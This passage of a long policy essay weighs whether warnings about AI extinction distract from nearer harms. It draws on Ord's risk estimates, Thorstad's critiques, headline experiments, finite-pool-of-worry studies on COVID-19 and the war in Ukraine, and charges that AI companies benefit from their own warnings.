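But nuclear war and climate change can also kill enormous numbers of people without ending humanity, and Ord's estimates leave those deaths out. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that there is a 1-in-10 chance this century of a nuclear war that kills five billion people but leaves survivors, and that climate change kills a million people a year for a hundred years. That would add 500 million expected deaths from nuclear war and 100 million from climate change.

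| Expected deaths over a century | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimates, existential catastrophes only | 800 million | 8 million | 8 million |
| AI estimate cut a hundredfold | 8 million | 8 million | 8 million |
| Ord's estimates, with other deaths added | 800 million | 508 million | 108 million |
| Both changes | 8 million | 508 million | 108 million |

Once the other deaths are included, AI's expected death toll is less than twice that of nuclear war, and it is lower than nuclear war's if AI's chance of killing everyone is below about 1 in 16. With both changes, nuclear war's expected toll is more than 60 times AI's. The table slightly understates the risk from AI because it leaves out disasters short of extinction that AI might cause, such as an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people.

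A longtermist would object to counting only people now alive. If future people count too, a war whose survivors can rebuild is a far smaller loss than one that leaves no such survivors, and the ranking moves back towards Ord's. So a climate campaigner and an AI safety advocate could agree on every probability and still rank the dangers differently, because they disagree about what humanity owes future people.

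Extra money is not always best spent on the largest risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a friendly review from 2020, notes that the estimates mainly measure the size of each risk, not how easily people could reduce it or how many are already trying. Ord did not treat his lower estimates for climate and nuclear risk as a reason to neglect them. In 2024 he judged that the climate risk had fallen, the nuclear risk had risen and the AI risk had moved in no clear direction. He called it a sad time for the nuclear field, which had lost a donor that supplied about 45% of its funding just as its experts were needed most.

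### The objection that the numbers have no basis

Ord's combined estimate for all existential risks was 1 in 6, and politicians have repeated it. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, questioned what such a specific number could mean. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such record exists for human extinction. Even the friendly review of Ord's figures expressed doubt that he could know them to within a factor of three. It also described as unclear whether "unaligned AI" included deliberate misuse, or people gradually handing more power to machines.

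Price answered that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either. People who manage risks often have to use experts' judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. Bengio compared such estimates to economists' long-range forecasts, which deserve some trust, and agreed that the estimates should not be the only basis for policy.

Bengio had tried in 2023 to make the guesswork easier to inspect. He asked people to estimate four probabilities, all assuming that regulation stays much as it is:

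- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, somebody will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if so, somebody will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then roughly

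P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two kinds of bad instruction occurs. Someone who puts *A*, *B* and *C* at 50% each and gives the defences a 90% chance of working gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.1, or just under 4%. With a 99% chance, the result is less than 0.4%. Two well-informed people could easily disagree that much about untried defences, and their risk estimates would then differ tenfold.

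Breaking the question into parts shows people where they disagree, but it cannot supply the missing evidence. This lack of evidence is a serious problem for anyone who uses Ord's table to argue that AI deserves a hundred times the concern of nuclear war. It is also a problem for many critics, because they can't know that the chance of extinction by AI is low enough to ignore if nobody can estimate it.

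### Thorstad's rejoinders

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, spent several years at Oxford among longtermists and became one of their most persistent critics. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Haimes (2025) that AI safety had distracted effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar. He said the movement had shifted "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of dollars a year from work that saves a life for about $5,000 to high salaries for people working on AI safety.

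Haimes estimated that spending on all AI safety work came to about $180 million in 2024. By that estimate, "billions" is much too high. About $136 million came from the funder Open Philanthropy, which gave just over twice as much to global health and wellbeing that year. Thorstad is still right to examine this spending, because a donor who gives away a fixed sum and openly compares causes can fund one only by giving less to another. In this case, the money came at the expense of people who might die of malaria rather than the victims of biased software.

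Thorstad also complained that people worried about extinction had taken over the term "AI safety", which should cover dangers such as military AI and the theft of data by foreign governments. A donor or official may then believe that safety has plenty of money when most of it goes to a single danger. This could happen even if the public cared more than ever about every harm from AI.

He also disputes the ranking on longtermists' own terms. Many of them believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second. He starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% a century,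 and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's extinction risk by a tenth. If the risk was 20%, it falls by two percentage points, and the future at stake is worth five centuries, counting the present one. Two per cent of five centuries is a tenth of a century. If the risk was 2%, it falls by only a fifth of a point, but the future at stake is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. A higher estimate of the risk doesn't make the reduction more valuable, because if the risk is high, the humanity that is saved will probably die soon of something else.

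Longtermists can escape this objection if humanity will become very safe once it gets through the next few centuries, but Thorstad thinks they have little evidence for this. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad makes the related complaint that common calculations of the value of preventing one catastrophe ignore the background risk from all the others.

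These are good arguments against the claim that extinction matters astronomically more than poverty. They are much weaker against Price or Bengio, who can base their case on people now alive. Even in Thorstad's simple model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of everything humanity would do in a century, which is more than almost any charity could achieve. In his best example, an action that cuts the risk by only one trillionth may well be worth less than lifting several people out of poverty. The comparison therefore depends mostly on how much a grant or a law can reduce the risk, which can't be determined from Ord's estimates or Thorstad's model.

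### An attempt to join the two concerns

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasted decisive and accumulative catastrophes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and proposed the idea of accumulative catastrophe as a way to reconcile the camps. For example, a country might survive two elections discredited by deepfakes, automated fraud that empties many people's savings, and a near-total loss of trust in official warnings, but then fall apart when an attack cuts off the electricity for a month. If collapses like this could spread and become permanent, money spent on fighting deepfakes would serve both camps.

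This reply works well for disinformation, fraud and attacks on infrastructure, but badly for harms that ruin individuals without threatening society as a whole. Osorio's arrest, for example, wronged him but did not bring civilization closer to collapse. The reply also won't satisfy someone who mainly fears a sudden loss of control, since a country with honest elections and sound banks could still build a system that it cannot stop.

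Some critics have also moved towards the middle. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, a European group that works mainly on present and near-future harms, takes long-term risks seriously. It objects only to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence and AGI receive while existing models urgently need rules. Because this objection is about proportion, many AI safety advocates could accept it without giving up their fears.

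### Where they gave ground

AI safety advocates made their largest concessions on whether AI risk competes with other causes. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk of extinction seriously distracts from other problems, but accepted that it could cause some distraction. Price agreed that time and money are limited and that people have to choose. Häggström expected, when he planned his essay, to find the two camps accusing each other equally. He found the accusations one-sided, but still thought the critics' main claim should be properly tested.

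In a remark Häggström quotes, Hinton ranked the threat from superhuman AI above bias and discrimination, but said that those harms were happening now and that people urgently needed to confront them. Some AI safety advocates have asked their colleagues never to present work on extinction as an alternative to work on present harms, because they think such comparisons are misleading and distract from the question of whether extinction is possible.

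Longtermists made the largest concession on the ranking itself. Bostrom had proposed that people who care equally about all generations should make reducing existential risk their only priority. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects this rule, on the grounds that people can improve the long-run future in many other ways and that following the rule could even do harm. But its alternatives are still ways of improving the long-run future, so they offer little to people facing harm now, such as a family in Memphis breathing the exhaust from a data centre's turbines.

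Bengio conceded some points about the purpose of regulation, but he did not agree to stop talking about catastrophe. He wanted regulation to centre on human rights and democracy, warned against concentrating power in a few companies, and described people's control over their own future as another human right that needs defending.

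## Whether worry about extinction reduces worry about other harms

Häggström called it an empirical question whether alarm about extinction takes coverage from other problems or brings more people to them. Two political scientists have since tested part of this by showing people frightening headlines about AI and asking how they rated its other harms, and an AI governance researcher tested part of it by counting searches, followers and grants. There is a much larger literature on how COVID-19 and war affected concern about the climate. In most of these studies, people who acquired a new fear kept their old ones, though they often talked much less about the old ones.

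### The argument from finite attention

Few people who call AI risk a distraction explain how it would distract from other harms. The clearest explanation is in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in *Noema* magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Three of them were academics in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google.

They pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. Attention is limited too, and people "take cues from each other about what to attend to", so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. Richards and colleagues feared that a danger as severe as extinction would distort public understanding, research funding and regulation even if it was very unlikely. They expected it to draw attention and resources away from other AI problems,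 including jobs, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decisions, and from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises.

They were milder than many critics. They thought most of the people giving the warnings were sincere and had not considered the side effects. They wanted some research on extinction to continue, but objected to making preventing extinction a global priority. An asteroid could also wipe out humanity, they wrote, but governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable.

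Richards and colleagues also claimed that putting extinction first may weaken efforts against known harms, but that "the converse is not true". The claim rests on their belief that AI would have to pass several "checkpoints", such as a fully automated economy, before it could threaten everyone, and that work on present problems would help people to stop it there. Anyone who doubts that people would notice the checkpoints in time has no reason to accept the claim. Finite attention doesn't support it either, since an hour that a regulator spends on biased software is also an hour not spent on runaway AI.

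The essay also treats attention, money and lawmaking as if they changed together. A woman living on the Norfolk coast may fear flooding as much as she did last year, even if she has read only about AI for a month. Her council may keep building a sea wall because it signed the contract before ChatGPT was released. Worry, attention and money can change separately, so evidence about one may reveal little about the others.

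The best-known theory is the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people can worry only so much, so concern about one threat lowers concern about another. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006), she advised campaigners to raise concern about global warming carefully, in case people became less concerned about other risks. Weber was treating climate change as a possible distraction from other risks, whereas many people now want to stop other issues from distracting from it.

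### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim most directly. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before each experiment so that they could not change them to fit the results.

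Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not differ between the groups.

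In the first study, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions.

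The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value measures how easily chance could produce such a difference, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. It is adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69, and with that many, a few will seem to be confirmed by chance.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
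|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
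| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As expected, the headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also rose, though only one increase was clearly more than chance. If people had a fixed amount of worry, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study. This fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and the distraction claim predicts it, because people who have just read about the end of humanity may find a deepfake less important by comparison. But the same participants, if anything, thought immediate harms more likely, and the fall did not recur in the larger third study. The published figures imply that the third study's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The unweighted average of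 the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The headlines may therefore have lowered this rating slightly, but a large effect is unlikely.

The impact scale may also be too coarse to detect much. In the third study, participants rated the impact of existential catastrophe about the same as that of immediate harms, but they probably didn't think job losses were as bad as the end of humanity. They may have given a high number to anything that sounded serious, which would make differences hard to detect.

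Hoes and Gilardi's title makes a stronger claim than their results section, where they report no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems, which is the wording that best fits the evidence.

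Hoes and Gilardi list "importance of other societal issues", the outcome most relevant to climate and nuclear campaigners, among the things they measured. However, they give no result for it in the article's main text, and they left the question out of the third study. The results they discuss all concern AI. These results are evidence against the fear that extinction headlines make people care less about biased software, but they don't show whether the same headlines make people care less about climate change or nuclear weapons.

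### What a few headlines cannot show

These experiments tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about other harms. But much of the distraction claim is that attention to extinction takes news stories, hearings and grants away from those harms. The experiments did not test this, since participants could read about extinction without giving up reading about anything else.

The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, while critics worry about years of coverage. By 2024 many people in the control group would already have heard warnings about extinction, so those shown the headlines had heard only slightly more. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples only for gender and ideology.

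The most important limitation is that the participants were members of the public, and legislators and funders may behave differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

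Warnings about extinction may also draw fewer volunteers away from causes such as climate than critics fear, because a warning can frighten people without moving them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did the least to mobilize them, while jobs and children did the most. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants the public to become more involved in AI policy, so they had good reason to look for the messages that work.

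### Climate concern during COVID-19

The 2020 pandemic gave researchers an unusually severe test of the "finite pool of worry", the idea that worrying more about one threat makes people worry less about others. It filled the news with a new threat for months, which no experiment could do. It was also sudden, had little to do with the climate, and frightened people far more than any open letter about AI.

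Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about its seriousness to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

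The same researchers examined 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of tweets in the year before the pandemic and 0.064% between March and August 2020, a fall of more than half. People were still concerned about climate change but mentioned it less.

The fall was steeper on American Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, studied every link that users there shared between August 2019 and December 2020. Climate change accounted for a median of 0.25% of each day's links before late March 2020 and 0.05% over the next four and a half months, a drop of 80%. The absolute number of climate links also fell, so the drop was not only due to an increase in links about the virus. Sharing of climate links recovered during that autumn's wildfires, then fell again.

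Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) studied both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. The study is some of the best evidence against the hypothesis, and Weber, who had proposed it, was a co-author.

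*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), an early version of their work, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As tweets and articles about COVID-19 increased, so did those about related problems such as the economy and unemployment, while those about unrelated problems such as climate change and terrorism decreased.

This fits the view that talk of extinction threatens climate and nuclear campaigners more than AI ethics advocates, who also focus on AI. But data centres have since linked AI more closely to the climate. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, a larger share than for meat production or air travel. Thinking about AI may give these people a reason to think about the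 climate.

### Evidence for a finite pool

Some researchers did find that concern fell. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analyses nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022, using lists of emotional words. When COVID-19 surged, people who tweeted about the climate used fewer words expressing fear and anxiety, even after accounting for hurricanes, wildfires, media coverage and the 2020 election. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. People who tweet about the climate are not typical of the public, and someone may write less fearfully without feeling less afraid. Still, the finding suggests that surveys have not settled the question.

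The British evidence is also less reassuring when people have to choose between priorities. Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, used another British panel, with tens of thousands of responses from November 2019 and June 2020. Respondents rated whether protecting the environment or economic growth should have priority, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average answer moved about a quarter of a point towards growth. The share of people who named climate change or the environment as the country's most important issue fell by about one percentage point.

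Beiser-McGrath and Evensen's team studied the same country in nearly the same months, and their findings can both be right. A person can rate climate change as extremely serious in both years and still name the pandemic as the most important issue in the second. The "most important issue" question effectively limits each person to one answer, so when many people switch to a new problem, fewer name the older ones. Parliaments and treasuries also have to choose between problems, so this ranking is a better guide than seriousness ratings to how a distracted public might affect climate policy.

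Even so, much of the change may have come from the economy rather than from fear of the virus. Among people who had not been anxious about the cost of living, those who became very anxious about it moved furthest towards prioritising growth. Warnings about AI, unlike the pandemic, do not close shops. *How is political trust associated with economic and environmental policy prioritization* found that the priority people across Europe gave to the environment fell notably between 2019 and 2023, a period of pandemic, war and inflation. The researchers do not identify a cause, and most of the fall came before the extinction warnings could have had much effect.

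How long people have had a worry may also matter. The 2008 recession reduced concern about climate change, according to earlier research, but COVID-19 barely did. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had by then become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If so, climate change is a poor guide to newer and less familiar problems. Many people have never heard of biased risk scores, for example, so other worries may more easily displace concern about them or prevent it from forming. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are somewhat reassuring, because concern about AI's immediate harms was fairly new in 2024 and mostly persisted after participants read the headlines.

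### War and the climate in Ukraine

In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) studied worry about climate change among people living through a war. In autumn 2023, more than a year and a half into Russia's full-scale invasion, interviewers telephoned 2,014 adults in Ukraine. They asked people how much the war had changed their lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about suffering from weather linked to climate change in the next three years.

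Just over half of the respondents rated the war's effect on their lives at 10, meaning that it had changed their lives completely. Of these people, 56% had high climate concern, against 44% of those who answered 5 or below. After Błaszczyk and Dyczek adjusted for age, gender, region and type of settlement, people who answered 10 had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low climate concern compared with those who answered 5 or below. People who answered between 6 and 9 did not differ significantly from that lowest group.

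On a simple reading of the finite pool, the people whom the war hit hardest should have had the least worry left for other threats. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that a catastrophe may instead destroy people's faith that the world is stable, which makes other disasters easier to imagine. But they had no survey from before the war, so the most affected people may always have worried more. Naturally anxious people may also have given high answers to both questions. Błaszczyk and Dyczek acknowledge that some people may not have distinguished climate change from the environmental damage of the war.

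Other research on war has produced mixed results. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about the climate falls during armed conflict. Błaszczyk and Dyczek mention an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans who were reminded of either COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who had read only about the climate. In another experiment, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action.

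Genschel's experiment is close to the one climate campaigners need. A researcher could replace Russian aggression with extinction by AI and ask the same questions about climate policy. Genschel's result suggests that support for a policy can fall even when worry doesn't, which would be worse for campaigners than any result in Hoes and Gilardi's tables.

Worry about the climate has not collapsed since 2023. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The hidden consensus on climate change* (2026) reports that three in four adults worldwide see climate change as a serious threat to their country, the highest share its World Risk Poll has recorded. Part of the rise may come from people who previously had no opinion, since far fewer now give that answer. The share might have risen further without the warnings about AI, but if those warnings have reduced worry about the climate worldwide, other causes have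 more than offset the effect.

### Searches, followers and grants

*Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) examines evidence from policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself nearer to the AI safety camp than to its critics, had noticed in late 2023 that both camps were making confident claims about distraction without looking for evidence. He thought the American executive order of October 2023 counted against distraction and the British summit that November counted slightly for it.

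He compared searches for AI ethics topics, advocates and organizations before and after the warnings of spring 2023. Most rose, with searches for "AI ethics" up by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure normally varies. But ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, so the rise alone is weak evidence of the warnings' effect.

Grunewald therefore built a simple causal model of weekly changes in public interest. In the model, general interest in AI can raise both interest in existential risk and interest in another topic, such as algorithmic bias. After controlling for this shared cause, he treated any remaining link as the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in the other topic. He applied the model to 14 search topics using data from January 2022 onwards.

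For ten of the 14 topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk appeared to raise searches for Emily Bender by 0.4 standard deviations and for Joy Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, by 0.3. It appeared to lower searches for "copyright" by 0.3. In his summary, Grunewald names only copyright as a topic that may have lost attention, but his table also shows a slightly negative estimate for "AI ethics" (−0.1, with a range that excludes zero). These effects are modest. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would take a topic from an average week to one with more searches than about 62% of weeks.

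The model works only if nothing else affects both kinds of search, which Grunewald says is unlikely. If a television programme had Hinton and Bender argue about extinction, viewers would look up both the danger and Bender, and anyone using the model would wrongly conclude that interest in one had caused interest in the other. "Copyright" is also a poor measure of concern about AI, because people look it up for many other reasons.

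Critics of the extinction warnings gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender each gained many suddenly, during or just after the weeks when extinction was in the news. Journalists who had quoted Hinton probably wanted someone to disagree with him. But a critic can become better known without drawing more attention to the harms she studies. If Whittaker spends an interview arguing that fears of extinction are unfounded, she has less time to discuss surveillance.

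Grunewald's grant figures are the only ones here about money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years and Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say by when.

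These grants make it very unlikely that funding collapsed immediately after the warnings. They are weaker evidence about slower effects, as Grunewald acknowledges, because foundations can take months to decide on a grant and longer to change their priorities. Some of the 2023 grants may have been decided before the warnings began. A list of grants also doesn't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction.

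Grunewald's comparison with environmentalism is inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet environmental politics has concentrated on climate change, whose worst effects lie ahead. An air-pollution specialist whom Grunewald cites didn't consider this a distraction, arguing that rich countries had largely dealt with dirty air before they turned to the climate and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution. The share of deaths due to air pollution has fallen over three decades, but it might have fallen faster if campaigners had focused less on climate change.

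Grunewald's figures on searches, followers and grants all concern AI, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for climate or nuclear groups. His list of grants includes $850,000 that the MacArthur Foundation gave in 2023 to the Algorithmic Justice League and another AI ethics group, AI for the People. The foundation had announced two years earlier that it would stop making nuclear grants. Nothing suggests that one decision led to the other, and the sum is small. But when a disarmament group loses a donor to AI, the money may go to people who also think extinction is a distraction.

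## Whether the warnings serve the companies that give them

Richards and colleagues thought that most people who warned of extinction were sincere and had overlooked the side effects. Many other critics are more suspicious, because the chief executives who give the warnings also sell the product. Their suspicion is older than the 2023 extinction statement. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, which appeared in March 2023, records the charge that Elon Musk talked about the danger to increase sales or win the race to develop AI, since he kept developing it. The survey replies that a person can fear a technology and still build it, because commercial pressure makes the race hard to stop.

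### What a company could gain

Warnings about AI might work as advertising. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists the ways talk of existential risk helps technology companies, the first being that it suggests their products are powerful and sophisticated. A manager who hears that future AI could overthrow humanity may conclude that today's chatbots can handle routine work such as invoicing. The day after the extinction statement, Salon quoted Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times, who wrote that OpenAI needed to persuade corporations that they had to "climb aboard" to survive the coming upheaval.

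Merchant was describing the fear of being left behind, which obviously helps sell software. The fear of extinction is less useful, because a customer such as a bank does not want a system that might escape its control. That fear may appeal more to investors, who are buying a share of whatever the company builds next.

A warning might also draw attention away from what a company is doing now. In a 2023 tweet quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, Emily Bender described "AI bros" who scream "Look a monster!" and said "we should make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask". In the cartoon, the monster is usually a man in a costume trying to scare people away from something valuable.

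Émile Torres, a historian of human extinction, predicted that "you'll never see these people signing a document like this" about harms that AI companies already cause. Less than two months later, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that included research on bias and privacy. Hanna and Bender called these commitments "toothless", so Torres was wrong about the signatures but perhaps right about how little the companies would promise. Salon also quoted the technology writer Robert Bateman, who pointed out that Altman had talked a few weeks earlier of leaving the European market over a proposed rule on disclosing training data. This is better evidence that the warnings serve the companies, because Altman was asking governments to worry about extinction while resisting a law that would have bound his company immediately.

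The most common charge in 2026 is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In the British newspaper Byline Times, Ahmed's *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (2026) accused AI firms of using "unproven extinction warnings" to justify restricting smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made the same accusation from the American right that month. It argued that only rich companies could afford the independent testing that Amodei wanted, and that limits on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, would hurt firms without billion-dollar budgets.

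Two other writers objected to the companies' influence over regulation, regardless of their motives. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) argued that letting the people building AI decide how they are governed is a more immediate danger than the machines they warn about. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine and that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but still opposed letting the industry police itself. It noted that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. With that much at stake, even a sincere person may be inclined to believe that the rules his company can accept are the safest ones.

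### Criti-hype

Some critics of technology companies may accidentally advertise the companies' products. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for this in a 2021 essay. It means criticism that accepts and spreads a company's exaggerated claims about what its technology can do, and disputes only whether that is good. A Vice podcast later applied the idea to AI doom and admitted that its own journalists were often fond of the genre.

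*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI systems that cannot do what their makers promise, shows how criti-hype can lead to bad laws. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion-reading software would let governments pick out dissidents in a crowd very accurately. That worry might lead Congress to ban the software at protests. But people do not all express emotions in the same way, so the software is unreliable wherever anyone uses it. A ban limited to protests would do nothing for a job applicant whom the software marks as dishonest, and it would help the manufacturer by implying that the product works.

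The argument depends on the claims being exaggerated, and there is good evidence that claims about emotion recognition are. For the most advanced AI, the evidence has shifted against this since 2021, and the warnings now refer to things that AI systems have done. In late November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude model had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough for them to set up an emergency review group. A critic who calls this hype has to dispute the result as well as the company's motive for publishing it. Some on the left, including Blix and Glimmer in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, now think that dismissing everything as hype is inadequate.

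### Warnings from people with little to sell

Many of the people who give the warning do not run AI companies. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google before he began to warn in public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 because of similar fears, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September with a warning of his own. Lichtenberg (2026) thought more senior people had given the same warning at least four times since 2023.

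People who warn about AI are independent of AI companies to varying degrees. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also invested in Anthropic. A scientist who leaves a company may gain fame, speaking invitations or a job at a non-profit. But these rewards do not depend on selling more AI, and several of these scientists are asking governments to restrict their former employers.

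Warnings can also cost a company money. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and some technologists blamed the company's talk of danger. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) describes a Financial Times count of official statements, posts and articles from that year. Of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei, five concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. If such talk were simply good marketing, OpenAI would probably do more of it, since it competes for many of the same customers. But Karpf described Anthropic as the company that was winning, so the count cannot rule out marketing.

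Companies have also fought bills written to prevent catastrophes. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was meant to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from future AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In a letter to its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

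This history counts against the idea that AI companies want any safety law they can get. It is weaker evidence against the charge that they want to burden small rivals, because the $100 million threshold exempted those rivals. It also gives some support to Torres and Bateman, since Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023 and his company opposed a specific bill the next year.

Critics have sometimes treated opposite actions as signs of the same motive. In 2023 Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch found it telling that the extinction statement did not ask for a pause, which might have frozen OpenAI's lead. In 2026 the chief executives did ask for a slowdown, and Karpf pointed out that one of them was ahead. Either suspicion may be right, but if a charge fits whatever executives do, their actions cannot test it. A better test is how much a proposed rule would hurt the company that proposes it.

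### The distraction claim as an industry argument

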